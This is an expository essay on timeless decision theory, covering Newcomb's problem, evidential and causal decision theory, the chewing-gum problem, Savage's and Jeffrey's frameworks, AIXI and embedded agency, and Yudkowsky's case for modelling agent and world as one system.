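# Timeless decision theory and the case for describing agent and world as one system

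## Newcomb's problem and the two standard decision theories

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of what an agent should do given what it believes and wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) proposed it in *Timeless Decision Theory* to resolve a decades-long dispute between two older theories, which a puzzle had set off. An agent that follows TDT chooses as if it were fixing the output of the computation it runs, wherever that computation occurs. The proposal is based on the claim that a decision theory should be able to describe the agent and the rest of the universe as one continuous system.

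Both older theories use expected utility. An agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much the agent wants it. For each act, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products. It then chooses the act with the largest sum. Yudkowsky illustrates this with ice cream. If chocolate has utility 10, vanilla 5 and nothing 0, then a 30% chance of vanilla (1.5) beats a 10% chance of chocolate (1.0), while a 50% chance of chocolate (5.0) beats a 90% chance of vanilla (4.5). The two theories disagree about which probability to use in the sum, but they recommend the same act in most everyday choices.

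### Two boxes and a Predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case where it does make a difference, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. A player faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Beforehand, a Predictor (in Yudkowsky's telling, a superintelligence from another galaxy) forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it foresaw one-boxing and left the box empty if it foresaw two-boxing. It has since moved on to its next game, so nothing the player does now can change the contents. The player has watched it play a thousand such games without error.

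| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes (the bottom row) yields $1,000 more in either column. One act *dominates* another when it does better in every possible state of the world. Under the dominance principle, an agent should choose the dominant act, provided the choice does not influence which state holds. The boxes are already full or empty, so this condition seems to be met, and the player should take both.

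The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the same thought with a friend who helped to prepare the boxes and can signal which choice would leave the player better off. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or holds the million. The player therefore knows her advice without looking at the signal, and could follow it even if she did not exist.

One-boxers object that everyone who took one box left with a million dollars, and everyone who took two left with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the winners were lucky in the options they were given. People who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying the ticket did not make them rich. On this view, every one-boxer had a full box in front of her and passed up a free $1,000. Some two-boxers add that the Predictor rewards irrationality, and that we can learn little about rationality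 from a game with such a rule.

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over what it is. The split was still roughly even in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, in which 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one, according to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

The dominance argument is weakest in its proviso that the states must be independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. This has the form of dominance reasoning, but it is plainly bad because studying changes his chance of passing. Independence could mean that the act does not *cause* the state, or that the act is not *evidence* about the state. The student's case lacks independence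 in both senses. In Newcomb's problem the two meanings give different answers, because the choice has no effect on what the box holds but is excellent evidence about it.

A payoff table doesn't settle the matter either, because the same game and payoffs can be tabulated in more than one way. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright redraw the table with the columns "Predictor is correct" and "Predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither row dominates. If the Predictor is reliable, nearly all the probability falls on the first column, and one-boxing looks far better. To choose between the tables, a theorist must already have a view about which sort of dependence matters.

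### Two formulas, one difference

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are the two standard views on that point. For an act *a* and possible outcomes *x* with utilities *u(x)*, their formulas for expected utility are:

| Theory | Expected utility of act *a* |
|---|---|
| EDT | Σ *u(x)* · P(*x* given *a*) |
| CDT | Σ *u(x)* · P(*x* given do(*a*)) |

EDT and CDT both calculate expected utility by summing over the same outcomes with the same utilities, but they use different probabilities. EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability of *x* on learning that one does *a*. CDT uses the probability of *x* if one were to intervene to bring about *a*, with everything that *a* cannot cause held fixed. Yudkowsky describes EDT as choosing the act one would be glad to hear one had chosen, and CDT as choosing the act one expects to have a good physical effect.

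The evidential formula comes from Richard Jeffrey. According to Schmidtz and Wright, Leonard Savage's earlier framework attached a single probability to each column of the table, whatever the agent did, and Jeffrey let that probability vary with the act. The causal formula came later and has several versions. Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability of a conditional ("if I were to take one box, the prediction would have been such-and-such") in 1972, while David Lewis built the causal facts into the description of the states. These versions give equivalent advice in cases that meet their background assumptions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Newcomb's problem meets them.

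Now take a Predictor that is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the player makes, and let utility be proportional to dollars. For an agent who follows EDT, the choice is itself news about the box:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box, and would prefer to take both only if the Predictor's accuracy fell almost to 50%.

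An agent who follows CDT begins from the chance that the box is already full. Call it *q*. Her choice cannot alter *q*, so the same *q* goes into both lines:

- one-boxing: *q* × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of *q*, which is the dominance argument expressed as a calculation. A causal agent who knows that she tends to take both boxes will expect the Predictor to have predicted this, so she will put *q* at about 1% and value two-boxing at $11,000. The evidential agent agrees with that figure. They disagree about what she would get by taking only one box this time, which she values at $10,000 and the evidential agent values at $990,000.

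Evidential reasoning also has an awkward consequence. Suppose the Predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the player pays a large fee, say $100,000. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes this case as an exercise and credits the point to Brian Skyrms. An evidential agent who sees the contents will take both boxes, whatever she sees, because her choice no longer gives her evidence about them. She knows this in advance, so refusing to pay is a sign that she will two-box and that the Predictor left the box empty. She therefore pays to stay ignorant. Defenders of CDT count this heavily against EDT. I don't think it settles the dispute, since a convinced one-boxer can accept the fee in exchange for a better prospect, but it does show that pursuing good news can lead an agent to pay a large sum to avoid information.

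### Causal graphs

Yudkowsky takes his definition of do(*a*) from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causal claims as graphs. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. Pearl's example, which Yudkowsky borrows, is a slippery sidewalk. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery.

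season → rain → wet → slippery

season → sprinkler → wet

The picture has numerical content. It implies that the probability of any complete state of affairs is a product with one factor for each variable, and that each factor depends only on the variable's direct causes:

P(season) · P(rain given season) · P(sprinkler given season) · P(wet given rain, sprinkler) · P(slippery given wet)

With Yudkowsky's figures, the probability that it is summer (25%) and dry (80%), with the sprinkler on (30%) and the sidewalk wet (99%) and slippery (80%), is 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.99 × 0.80, or a little under 5%. The graph could be wrong. For instance, it leaves out any direct effect of the season on how wet the sidewalk is, and measurements could show that there is one.

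That exclusion is an instance of *screening off*. Someone who knows nothing else about the day can learn something about whether the sidewalk is wet by hearing that it is summer, but not if they already know that it isn't raining and that the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler together screen off the season from the wetness.

The general requirement is the *Markov condition*, which says that each variable, given its direct causes, must be independent of everything it does not affect. Removing the season from the graph violates this condition. The reduced graph has no connection between rain and sprinkler, so it wrongly predicts that they are independent, when they actually vary together because the season affects both. In Yudkowsky's version of the condition, each variable is a function of its direct causes and an error term, which stands for whatever the modeller has left out, and the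 error terms must be independent of one another. If two of them are correlated, the graph is missing something. He adds that people already reason this way. If two coins in distant places produced the same thousand flips, nobody would accept that as just an unexplained correlation.

The notation do(*a*) stands for an *intervention*. If a neighbour *sees* that the sidewalk is wet, she should raise her estimate that it has rained. If she instead *makes* it wet with a bucket, she should expect it to be slippery, but she has learned nothing about rain. To represent the bucket, one sets "wet" to true and deletes the arrows that lead into it, which removes the factor P(wet given rain, sprinkler) from the product. The probabilities of season, rain and sprinkler stay the same, and only those of variables downstream of "wet" change.

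In Yudkowsky's graph of the standard causal analysis, the player's state of mind at 7 a.m. causes both her choice at 8 a.m. and, through the Predictor, the contents of the box. This common cause accounts for the whole correlation between the choice and the contents. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by cutting the arrow from the player's earlier state of mind to her choice. Without that arrow, the choice carries no information about what is in the box.

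### The chewing-gum problem

If Newcomb's problem were the only test, a reader who favours one-boxing could adopt EDT and stop there. Yudkowsky sets a second problem beside it in which EDT, read simply, goes wrong. A study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who don't. Then a second study finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and breaks the death rates down by gene:

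| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% die | 99% die |
| CGTA absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Whichever row a person is in, chewing lowers the risk. A test-tube experiment even shows that saliva from chewing can kill the bacteria responsible. Chewers die more often because the gene causes both the abscesses and the taste for gum. (The two studies do not quite fit together: no mix of the chewers in the table could reach 90%, and no mix of the abstainers could get down to 10%. Nothing in the argument turns on this.)

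Yudkowsky doesn't say exactly how common the gene is in each group, so suppose that half the population chews, and that 95% of chewers and 5% of abstainers carry it. An agent who applies the evidential formula to these statistics treats her own choice as evidence of whether she carries the gene. If she chews, she is probably a carrier, and her risk of death is about 85%. If she abstains, it is about 15%, so she abstains. A causal agent removes the arrow from gene to chewing in the causal graph and uses the same 50% chance of carrying the gene for both acts. Her risk is 48.5% with gum and 55% without, so she chews.

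Most people side with the causal agent here. Refusing the gum doesn't change anyone's genes. It only spares the person a piece of bad news, and it takes away some protection. Philosophers usually call this kind of case Solomon's problem, after Allan Gibbard and William Harper's version about King Solomon. In a more common version, a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. Yudkowsky avoids that one because smoking really does cause cancer, and what people know about real cigarettes tends to influence their answers.

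Defenders of EDT reply with the *tickle defence*, which Ellery Eells developed. The gene presumably works by making people want gum, and an agent can notice that want, the "tickle", before she decides whether to chew. Once she has noticed it, she already has whatever evidence it offers about her genes, and chewing adds none. In graphical terms, the desire screens off the act from the gene, so EDT gives her no reason to avoid chewing.

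This is a reasonable reply, but it assumes that agents know their own motives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several critics who object that not all agents do. Eells answered with a more elaborate version in which the agent treats her tentative decision as evidence, reconsiders, and repeats this until the decision settles. Yudkowsky objects that nothing guarantees it will. A worse problem for one-boxers is that, by Eells's own account, the reasoning that gives the right answer about the gum also leads an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and so to give up the million. This happens because her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires screens off her choice from the prediction.

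None of these positions gives the pair of answers many people find natural, taking one box and chewing the gum. Simple EDT gives one box and no gum, while CDT and EDT with the tickle defence both give two boxes and gum. Yudkowsky designed TDT to give the natural pair. To justify treating the two problems differently, he needs a real difference between them, and it is hard to find one on the causal graphs above. In each, a common cause affects both the act and what the agent cares about, and the act doesn't influence that cause. Gibbard and Harper thought the two cases had the same structure, and most two-boxers agree.

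Nozick had already posed this challenge in his 1969 paper. He favoured taking both boxes but was not satisfied with his own argument for it, so he asked one-boxers what makes it right to set dominance aside in Newcomb's problem but follow it in the other cases. He also warned two-boxers against claiming victory if one-boxers had no answer. A two-boxer who holds that the gum case and Newcomb's problem are the same problem still has to explain why the first seems clear to nearly everyone and the second does not.

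## Where existing theories put the agent outside the world

In the chewing-gum problem, the gene affects only the agent's taste for gum, whereas in Newcomb's problem, the Predictor forecasts the reasoning by which she will choose. The causal graphs don't show this difference. A theory can use it only if the theory describes her reasoning as part of the world, and most formal theories of decision do not. They contain a *Cartesian boundary*, a division between the deciding agent and the world she acts on. The name refers to Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. The boundary is easy to miss because it is usually built into the definitions rather than stated as an assumption.

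### Savage's acts and states

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic account of choice under uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954). He calls the object that a person is concerned about "the world". A *state* is a description of the world that omits nothing relevant, and a *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person. An *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

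His example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, beside it. The world is the sixth egg. It has two states, and the cook has three acts:

| | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

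On this definition, an act is a row of the table. Savage would count two rows with the same entry in every column as one act.

A state therefore cannot include what the cook does. In the left-hand column, one state leads to three different consequences, depending on the act. Suppose the state were instead "the egg is good and the cook throws it away". The function for breaking the egg into the bowl would have to assign a consequence to that state, but none fits, because in that state the egg never reaches the bowl. We could stipulate that every act has the consequence the state already implies, here a five-egg omelet and a wasted egg. But applying that rule to every state would make the three rows identical. By Savage's criterion, the cook would then have only one act and so no choice to make.

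Savage doesn't raise this point, though it applies to one of his own examples. He lists possible "worlds" of increasing size, from one egg up to the entire past, present and future history of the universe. That history would include what the cook does with the egg, so it could not serve as a state. Savage's main objection to it is that it is vague, and he adds that small worlds are often simpler to work with. People who always model small worlds rarely have reason to notice that they have left themselves out.

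Savage treats the cook's later choices the same way. If a rotten egg spoils the omelet, the cook must decide what to have for breakfast instead. Savage handles this decision by replacing the act "break it into the bowl" with several longer ones, such as "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". The person chooses a whole plan once, as a single act, so everything she will ever do is part of that act and not part of the description of the world.

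Savage proved that a person whose preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms can be described by a probability P(*s*) for each state and a utility *u* for each consequence. She ranks each act *f* by the sum

Σ P(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*))

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* makes two complaints about this framework. First, the agent assigns probabilities only to states, so she has none for the proposition "I choose act *f*". Second, the theorem requires her to rank every function from states to consequences, however absurd. The cook, for example, must rank an act that yields a six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is rotten and destroys the other five if it is good. Both complaints arise because the framework treats acts as mathematical functions rather than as events in the world.

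The boundary between agent and world causes no problem in the egg example, because the cook's character is unrelated to whether the egg is rotten. It matters a great deal in Newcomb's problem, because the framework cannot represent the player's choice as evidence about what is in the box.

### Nozick's two kinds of state

Nozick's 1969 paper uses both states that leave out the act and states that include it. Most of his tables follow Savage, with acts as rows and states as columns. But he defines dominance using *partitions* of the states of the world, which divide the states into groups, so each column is now a group of more detailed states. This could be harmless, since Savage also allows it. In a world of a dozen eggs, for instance, "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 detailed states, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven.

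But one of Nozick's regroupings needs more detail than Savage's states can hold. In a note he defines the state "the Predictor is correct" like this:

correct = (take one box *and* the box is full) *or* (take both boxes *and* the box is empty)

No grouping of "full" and "empty" produces the state "the Predictor is correct", because that state depends on what the player does. Schmidtz and Wright describe their two tables of Newcomb's problem as two partitions of the same world. That world can't be one of Savage's, because his worlds don't include the agent's act. If the box is full and the Predictor is correct, the player has taken one box, so a world detailed enough to contain both facts also contains the act.

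In another note, Nozick goes further and treats the acts themselves as the states. A person prefers outcome *p* to *q*, and *q* to *r*. Act A yields *p* if she does B, and *r* if she does A. Act B yields *q* if she does A, and *r* if she does B. She will get *r* whatever she does. Suppose she tosses a fair coin to decide, so each state has a probability of one half. If we use these probabilities to calculate the expected utility of both acts, A is worth ½*u*(*p*) + ½*u*(*r*) and B is worth ½*u*(*q*) + ½*u*(*r*), so A looks better. If we instead use the probability of each state given the act, both are worth *u*(*r*), as they should be. A theory that includes acts in its states therefore has to let probabilities vary with the act, as Jeffrey's does.

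### Jeffrey's acts as propositions

In the chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey reaches this position by starting from an earlier theory by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which a state of nature has the same utility whichever option the person takes. That seems wrong for someone who would rather earn $1,000 than steal it. The remedy is to split each state in which she gains the money into two, one where she earned it and one where she stole it. Each point in the enlarged space then describes both her choice and the rest of nature, which Jeffrey calls a "naturalistic view of the decision-maker".

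An act is then a proposition like any other, which is to say a set of points, and to choose an act is to make the proposition true. Jeffrey defines the *desirability* of a proposition A as the expected utility given that A is true:

des A = E(*u* given A)

This is the evidential formula, and it applies to every proposition, whether or not anyone can bring it about. Take again the Predictor that is right 99% of the time, and an agent who starts out equally likely to take one box or two:

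| | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 49.5% | $1,000,000 |
| One box, empty | 0.5% | $0 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.5% | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes, empty | 49.5% | $1,000 |

"I take one box" and "I take both" keep their earlier values of $990,000 and $11,000, and the same calculation gives $1,000,010 for "the box is full" and $990 for "the box is empty". The agent prefers a full box much as she might prefer a sunny day tomorrow, although she can't cause either. Nothing in the mathematics marks the first two propositions as acts and the last two as facts about the world.

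Skyrms (1990) points out that anyone who applies Jeffrey's framework to a particular decision must still first pick out the propositions that the agent has the power to make true. This division is much weaker than Savage's, because the selected propositions remain in the same space as the others and keep their probabilities and their bearing on everything else.

There is a harder difficulty. If an agent already has a probability for her own act, it is unclear what remains for her to decide. Jeffrey's answer is that a person who deliberates treats the probabilities of her options as inputs, which drive her other probabilities and are not driven by them. He then uses this answer to question whether Newcomb's problem is a decision problem at all. Let A be "I take one box" and B be "the box is full". The odds on A follow from four conditional probabilities:

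P(A) / P(not A) = [P(A given B) · P(B given not A)] / [P(not A given B) · P(B given A)]

Suppose the Predictor is right 99% of the time, both among people who make a given choice and among people for whom it makes a given prediction. The odds that the agent takes one box rather than two are then (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.99) = 1. She must therefore regard herself as 50% likely to take one box, and deliberation cannot change that figure without contradicting the description of the problem. In ordinary decisions, only the probabilities given her act are fixed, and the probabilities of her act given the state of the world change as she makes up her mind.

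A one-boxer can fairly reply that her calculation used only the Predictor's accuracy given each choice, so the problem does not need the other figures. Even so, Jeffrey's agent does not treat her own act quite like any other event. The asymmetry is now in how the agent's beliefs change while she deliberates, rather than in how the theory describes the world.

### The cut in causal decision theory

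CDT can start from the same kind of description as Jeffrey's theory and still end up with a boundary close to Savage's. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set this out for a single decision. A hidden state *s*, such as the contents of the opaque box, has a causal arrow to the act *a*, and both have arrows to the outcome *e*:

P(*s*, *a*, *e*) = P(*s*) · P(*a* given *s*) · P(*e* given *s*, *a*)

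The middle factor is the model's only account of where the act comes from. EDT keeps it, and so learns about the hidden state from the act. CDT intervenes on the act, which deletes the factor:

| Theory | Probability of outcome *e* |
|---|---|
| EDT | Σ P(*e* given *s*, *a*) · P(*s* given *a*) |
| CDT | Σ P(*e* given *s*, *a*) · P(*s*) |

Once the factor is gone, nothing in the model influences the act, which comes from outside the model. If the state and the act together determine the outcome, the causal calculation is also the same as Savage's, because each state has one probability whatever the agent does, and each act assigns an outcome to each state.

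The two boundaries differ, though. *Subjective Naturalism* distinguishes a *framework*, which represents an agent's beliefs and preferences, from a *rule*, which picks an act. Savage's boundary is part of his framework, so his agent cannot have beliefs about what she will choose. CDT is a rule that can be added to Jeffrey's framework, so a causal agent can believe that her choice has causes and can assign it a probability. She sets those beliefs aside only while she compares her options. Doing so gives the sensible answer in the chewing-gum problem, but Yudkowsky objects that in Newcomb's problem it removes a connection she ought to keep.

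Savage's boundary does not by itself favour CDT. Everitt and colleagues argue that his theory cannot properly express Newcomb's problem, because it takes the probability of each outcome under each act as given. A modeller could obtain those probabilities by conditioning on the act or by intervening on it, and the theory allows either. She therefore takes a side while setting up the problem, both when she chooses between these methods and when she chooses the columns of a Newcomb table.

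### AIXI

The boundary between agent and world is clearest in a theory of an agent that has to learn about its world from scratch. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the idea with the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He may not know which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

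AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, is a mathematical ideal of such a player. At each step it sends out an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. It chooses its action at step *k*, with *m* as the last step that counts, by this formula:

*a*ₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] · Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The last sum is AIXI's model of the environment. It runs over every computer program *q* that, when fed AIXI's actions, outputs exactly the observations and rewards in question. Each program is one hypothesis about the environment, and its weight halves with each additional bit of its length, ℓ(*q*), so a program 10 bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. The rest of the formula averages over the possible percepts (observations and rewards) at each future step, assuming that AIXI will pick the best action at each of its turns, and selects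 the present action with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose that one available action would cause a machine to crush the computer on which AIXI runs. Some program *q* could describe the machine and return no reward from then on, but the formula cannot describe a future in which AIXI is no longer there to choose. Every program takes AIXI's actions as an input, so no program describes the computation that produces them. The look-ahead also continues after the computer breaks, because each later "max" still stands for a free choice by an intact AIXI.

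Demski and Garrabrant give another reason why AIXI cannot model itself as part of its world. Every environment AIXI considers is a computer program, but no program can carry out AIXI's own calculation, because that calculation runs over all possible programs. So none of AIXI's hypotheses can contain an exact copy of AIXI.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, call such agents immortal. They point out that AIXI cannot predict, even in principle, that someone will alter its source code or memory, and neither can a version with limited time and memory. They warn that an agent that does not recognise that outside events can change its memory or its computing device may tend to take very high risks.

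### Agents that the environment computes

Orseau and Ring move the agent into the world in two stages. First, they store its code and memory in the environment. At each time step, the agent's current program proposes its successor, but the environment determines which program actually runs next. An outside device with unlimited computing power still carries out the computation, but the agent is now mortal and can in principle make predictions about its own code. Because the environment has access to the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any given agent, there is an environment that always gives an agent with that code a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

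The second step abolishes the outside device, so that the environment runs the agent's program as well as storing it. The agent then has only as much time and memory as the environment provides. The value of a history is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ given π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · *u*(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

Here πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at time *t*, ρ gives the probabilities with which the environment produces the next content, and γₜ is the weight on utility at time *t*. The formula contains no actions or observations, and represents the agent as part of the world's history.

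Their illustration uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best agent is the starting square whose heart is expected to last longest, and it may need to sense and dodge the gliders. Once the cells begin to interact, the line between agent and surroundings may blur or vanish.

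The choice of the agent's starting program remains outside the world. The formula ranks these programs, so it can guide whoever writes the program. Orseau and Ring accept that only the process that sets the initial program, such as a team of programmers, makes a genuine choice, and they add that the programmers are part of the environment too. They also avoid the problem of how an agent should reason about itself, because they calculate the value of every possible program and select the best, whether or not it reasons about itself. This tells us what a good embedded agent would achieve, but not how it should weigh its options, which is the purpose of a decision theory.

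Everitt and colleagues keep the agent's point of view. Their agent alternates between acting and receiving percepts over a fixed lifetime, and the environment has a hidden state that includes facts about the agent that the agent cannot observe directly. The agent's model of the environment assigns probabilities to its own future actions. Each probability must be above zero, because the agent cannot calculate the consequences of an action to which it assigns probability zero. The agent looks for a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each history it might observe, and it may plan only actions that it will still want to take when the time comes.

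EDT extends to this setting in two ways. The agent can treat only its next action as evidence about the hidden state, or it can treat its whole future policy as evidence. Everitt and colleagues separate the two with a story about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent may pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If it doesn't, it may later meet a kitten, and can pet it or not. Petting is pleasant and does not cause infection, but infected agents are more likely to do it. They wrote a program for each theory, with these results:

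| Theory | Evidence it uses | Newcomb's problem | Doctor and kitten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | next action | one box | sees doctor, would not pet |
| Policy-evidential | whole future policy | one box | no doctor, would not pet |
| Causal | neither | two boxes | sees doctor, would pet |

The policy-evidential agent notes at the outset that it would not pet a kitten if it met one. It takes this as a sign that it is healthy, so it decides the doctor isn't worth the fee. The action-evidential agent doesn't make this inference until a kitten appears.

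The requirement on planning mostly prevents the policy-evidential agent from exploiting this kind of reasoning. For example, the agent can't try to make rain less likely by planning to behave wildly out of character whenever it rains, because once it was raining, it would no longer want to carry out the plan.

Everitt and colleagues prove that CDT has only one extension. One can define a causal agent that intervenes on its whole future policy instead of its next action, but the two versions always agree about the next percept. Each intervention cuts the arrows into an action, so future actions carry no information about the hidden state, and they cannot affect a percept that comes before them. An agent that never treats its own actions as evidence therefore has no distinction between what Everitt and colleagues call "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am".

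Everitt and colleagues also show how much CDT depends on where the modeller puts uncertainty. A model can place it in the hidden state, which is already settled, or in chance events still to come. If the modeller moves all of it from the hidden state to later chance, the probabilities of what the agent will observe given its actions stay the same, and so do the choices of both evidential agents. The causal agent, however, now acts like the action-evidential one. In Newcomb's problem, this means pretending that a lottery fills the box after the choice, with odds that depend on the choice, and CDT then takes one box. They know of no general principle for deciding where the uncertainty belongs.

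They do not claim to have removed the boundary. In their view, neither CDT nor EDT is fully physicalistic, because neither models the environment as containing the agent. If an agent plays against an opponent that runs the same source code, the two choices must match. That link is logical, not causal, so their causal graphs leave it out. They describe TDT as more physicalistic, but say that no one had yet explicitly formalised it.

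### Four features of an embedded agent

An *embedded agent* is a physical part of the world it reasons about and acts in. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, and list four features of agents like her.

Emmy has no well-defined channels for input and output. Alexei's game is a function from button presses to pictures, and he looks for the best input. Emmy's choice is another fact about her environment, and since she will take only one action, it isn't clear what it means for that action to be better than the ones she doesn't take. She is also smaller than her environment. AIXI weighs every computable world in full detail, but Emmy can't hold even one complete description of her world, so she can't learn by starting with all the possibilities and ruling them out.

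Emmy can reason about and improve herself, so she has to judge whether a change to her own thinking would be an improvement. She is also made of the same kind of parts as everything else. Her surroundings can damage or alter those parts, and processes inside her may work against her goals.

Demski and Garrabrant warn that these features are entangled. Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts she can change. And if her environment is much larger than she is, it may contain other copies of her, in which case she would have no clearly defined output channel. If two copies have had the same experiences and run the same program, whether Emmy controls one body or both depends on where she draws the boundary around herself.

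## The argument for describing agent and world as one system

Emmy's difficulties arise because an agent is part of the world, which few people would deny. Yudkowsky bases a requirement on this fact. In the last part of the paper that introduced TDT, he writes that a decision theory should be compatible with a *grand-system view*, which describes the universe as one system that includes the agent and "marks no special boundary where the observer is located". He gives three reasons at the end of a longer discussion of free will, which contains much of the argument. He thinks CDT appeals to people because of their intuitions about change and control, and that those intuitions put the agent outside the world.

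Set out in steps, his reasoning is roughly this:

1. Human beings consist of the same matter as everything else and obey the same laws, so a decision is an event in the universe like any other.
2. The universe as a whole has one future. That future cannot change, because nothing exists outside the universe to disturb it.
3. A choice therefore never changes the future of the whole. It still determines what happens, because the outcome follows from it.
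4. So the fact that an agent cannot change something does not show that her choice has no bearing on it. This applies to the contents of the opaque box.
5. A description that includes the agent is simpler than one with a boundary, lets her describe herself as she describes others, and is closer to the truth.
6. Other things being equal, a decision theory should be able to use such a description.

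The steps about change answer one argument for taking both boxes. The steps about description form a separate argument, and someone could accept either set of steps without the other.

### An agent beside physics and an agent within it

Yudkowsky begins with the worry that physics leaves no room for choice, which he draws as a causal graph:

physics → decision ← agent

Suppose that a complete account of the past fixes the decision, so that one option has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0. Then

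P(decision given physics) = P(decision given physics, agent)

Anyone who knows the physics learns nothing more from knowing about the agent, so the arrow from "agent" to "decision" looks idle. Physics seems to make the choice, and the feeling of control seems to be an illusion. An older fear has the same form, with the future in place of physics:

future → consequence ← agent

Here the outcome is already in a book that nobody has read yet, and the agent's efforts make no difference to it.

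Yudkowsky objects that both graphs put the agent outside nature. In his third graph, the agent is inside "physics", and the decision follows from the agent. Whatever a person determines, physics determines too, because the person is part of physics.

The equation still holds in the third graph, but for a different reason. In the first graph, physics and the agent are competing causes, and the agent has no effect because physics already determines the outcome. In the third, a complete account of the physics already includes the agent's brain, so mentioning the agent again adds no information. Yudkowsky compares psychology to aerodynamics. The concept of drag lets people predict an airplane's motion without calculating the path of every atom, but drag is not an extra force on those atoms beyond the ones physics already describes.

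He also describes a world in which choices really would make no difference. An alien Author writes a novel that includes World War II, then re-enacts it with living players while hidden machines keep events to the plot. If Hitler refuses his part, the machines alter his mind or give some other German the same ambitions, so the war happens whatever the players decide. Our world has no such machinery, as far as anyone knows. Its outcomes may follow from the past, but they do so through people's decisions. Imagining a different decision followed by the same future therefore means imagining an extra coincidence, much like supposing that a black hole had swallowed the Solar System in 1933 and the Allies had still won the war.

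### Why the future of the whole cannot change

People do speak of changing the future, and Yudkowsky explains what they mean with the idea of a *future-in-isolation*, the future a subsystem would have if nothing outside disturbed it. His earlier blog post *Timeless Control* (2008) uses the example of a rock rolling down a hill. If we calculate this future from the exact present state of the rock and the hill, the rock reaches the bottom. If someone then reaches in and stops the rock, the same calculation from the new state has it staying where it is. The future-in-isolation has changed because it is a property of a subsystem at a particular time, and the subsystem was in different states at the two times.

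Nothing exists outside the universe that could interfere with it, so its future-in-isolation is its actual future. If its laws are deterministic, calculating that future gives the same result from any starting time. Yudkowsky compares this to the conservation of energy. A toy box gains mass when a child puts toys in it, but the total energy of the universe stays the same.

Change also requires two different times. A lamp that is off at 7:00 and on at 7:02 has changed, but its state *at 7:02* is a single fact. For that fact to change, the lamp would have to be off at 7:02 and then, in a second kind of time, on at 7:02. *Timeless Control* calls this "meta-time" and points out that it would not help. Each moment of meta-time would be as unchangeable as a moment of ordinary time, so changing one would require a third kind of time.

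On this account, a person who says she has changed her future has changed only her prediction of it. For example, she might expect not to get tenure, work harder, and then expect to get it. By describing this as changing her future, she treats the rest of the world as a subsystem and herself as an outside force acting on it.

Someone might object that free will acts on physics from outside. In *Timeless Control*, Yudkowsky replies by counting free will and physics together as one larger system, which again has only one future. This does not show that the larger system would be "fully determined", as he claims, because a universe with genuine chance events also has only one actual future, even though its past does not settle which one. A single history is enough to support the claim that the future of the whole cannot change, but the graphs of physics and decision also require determinism.

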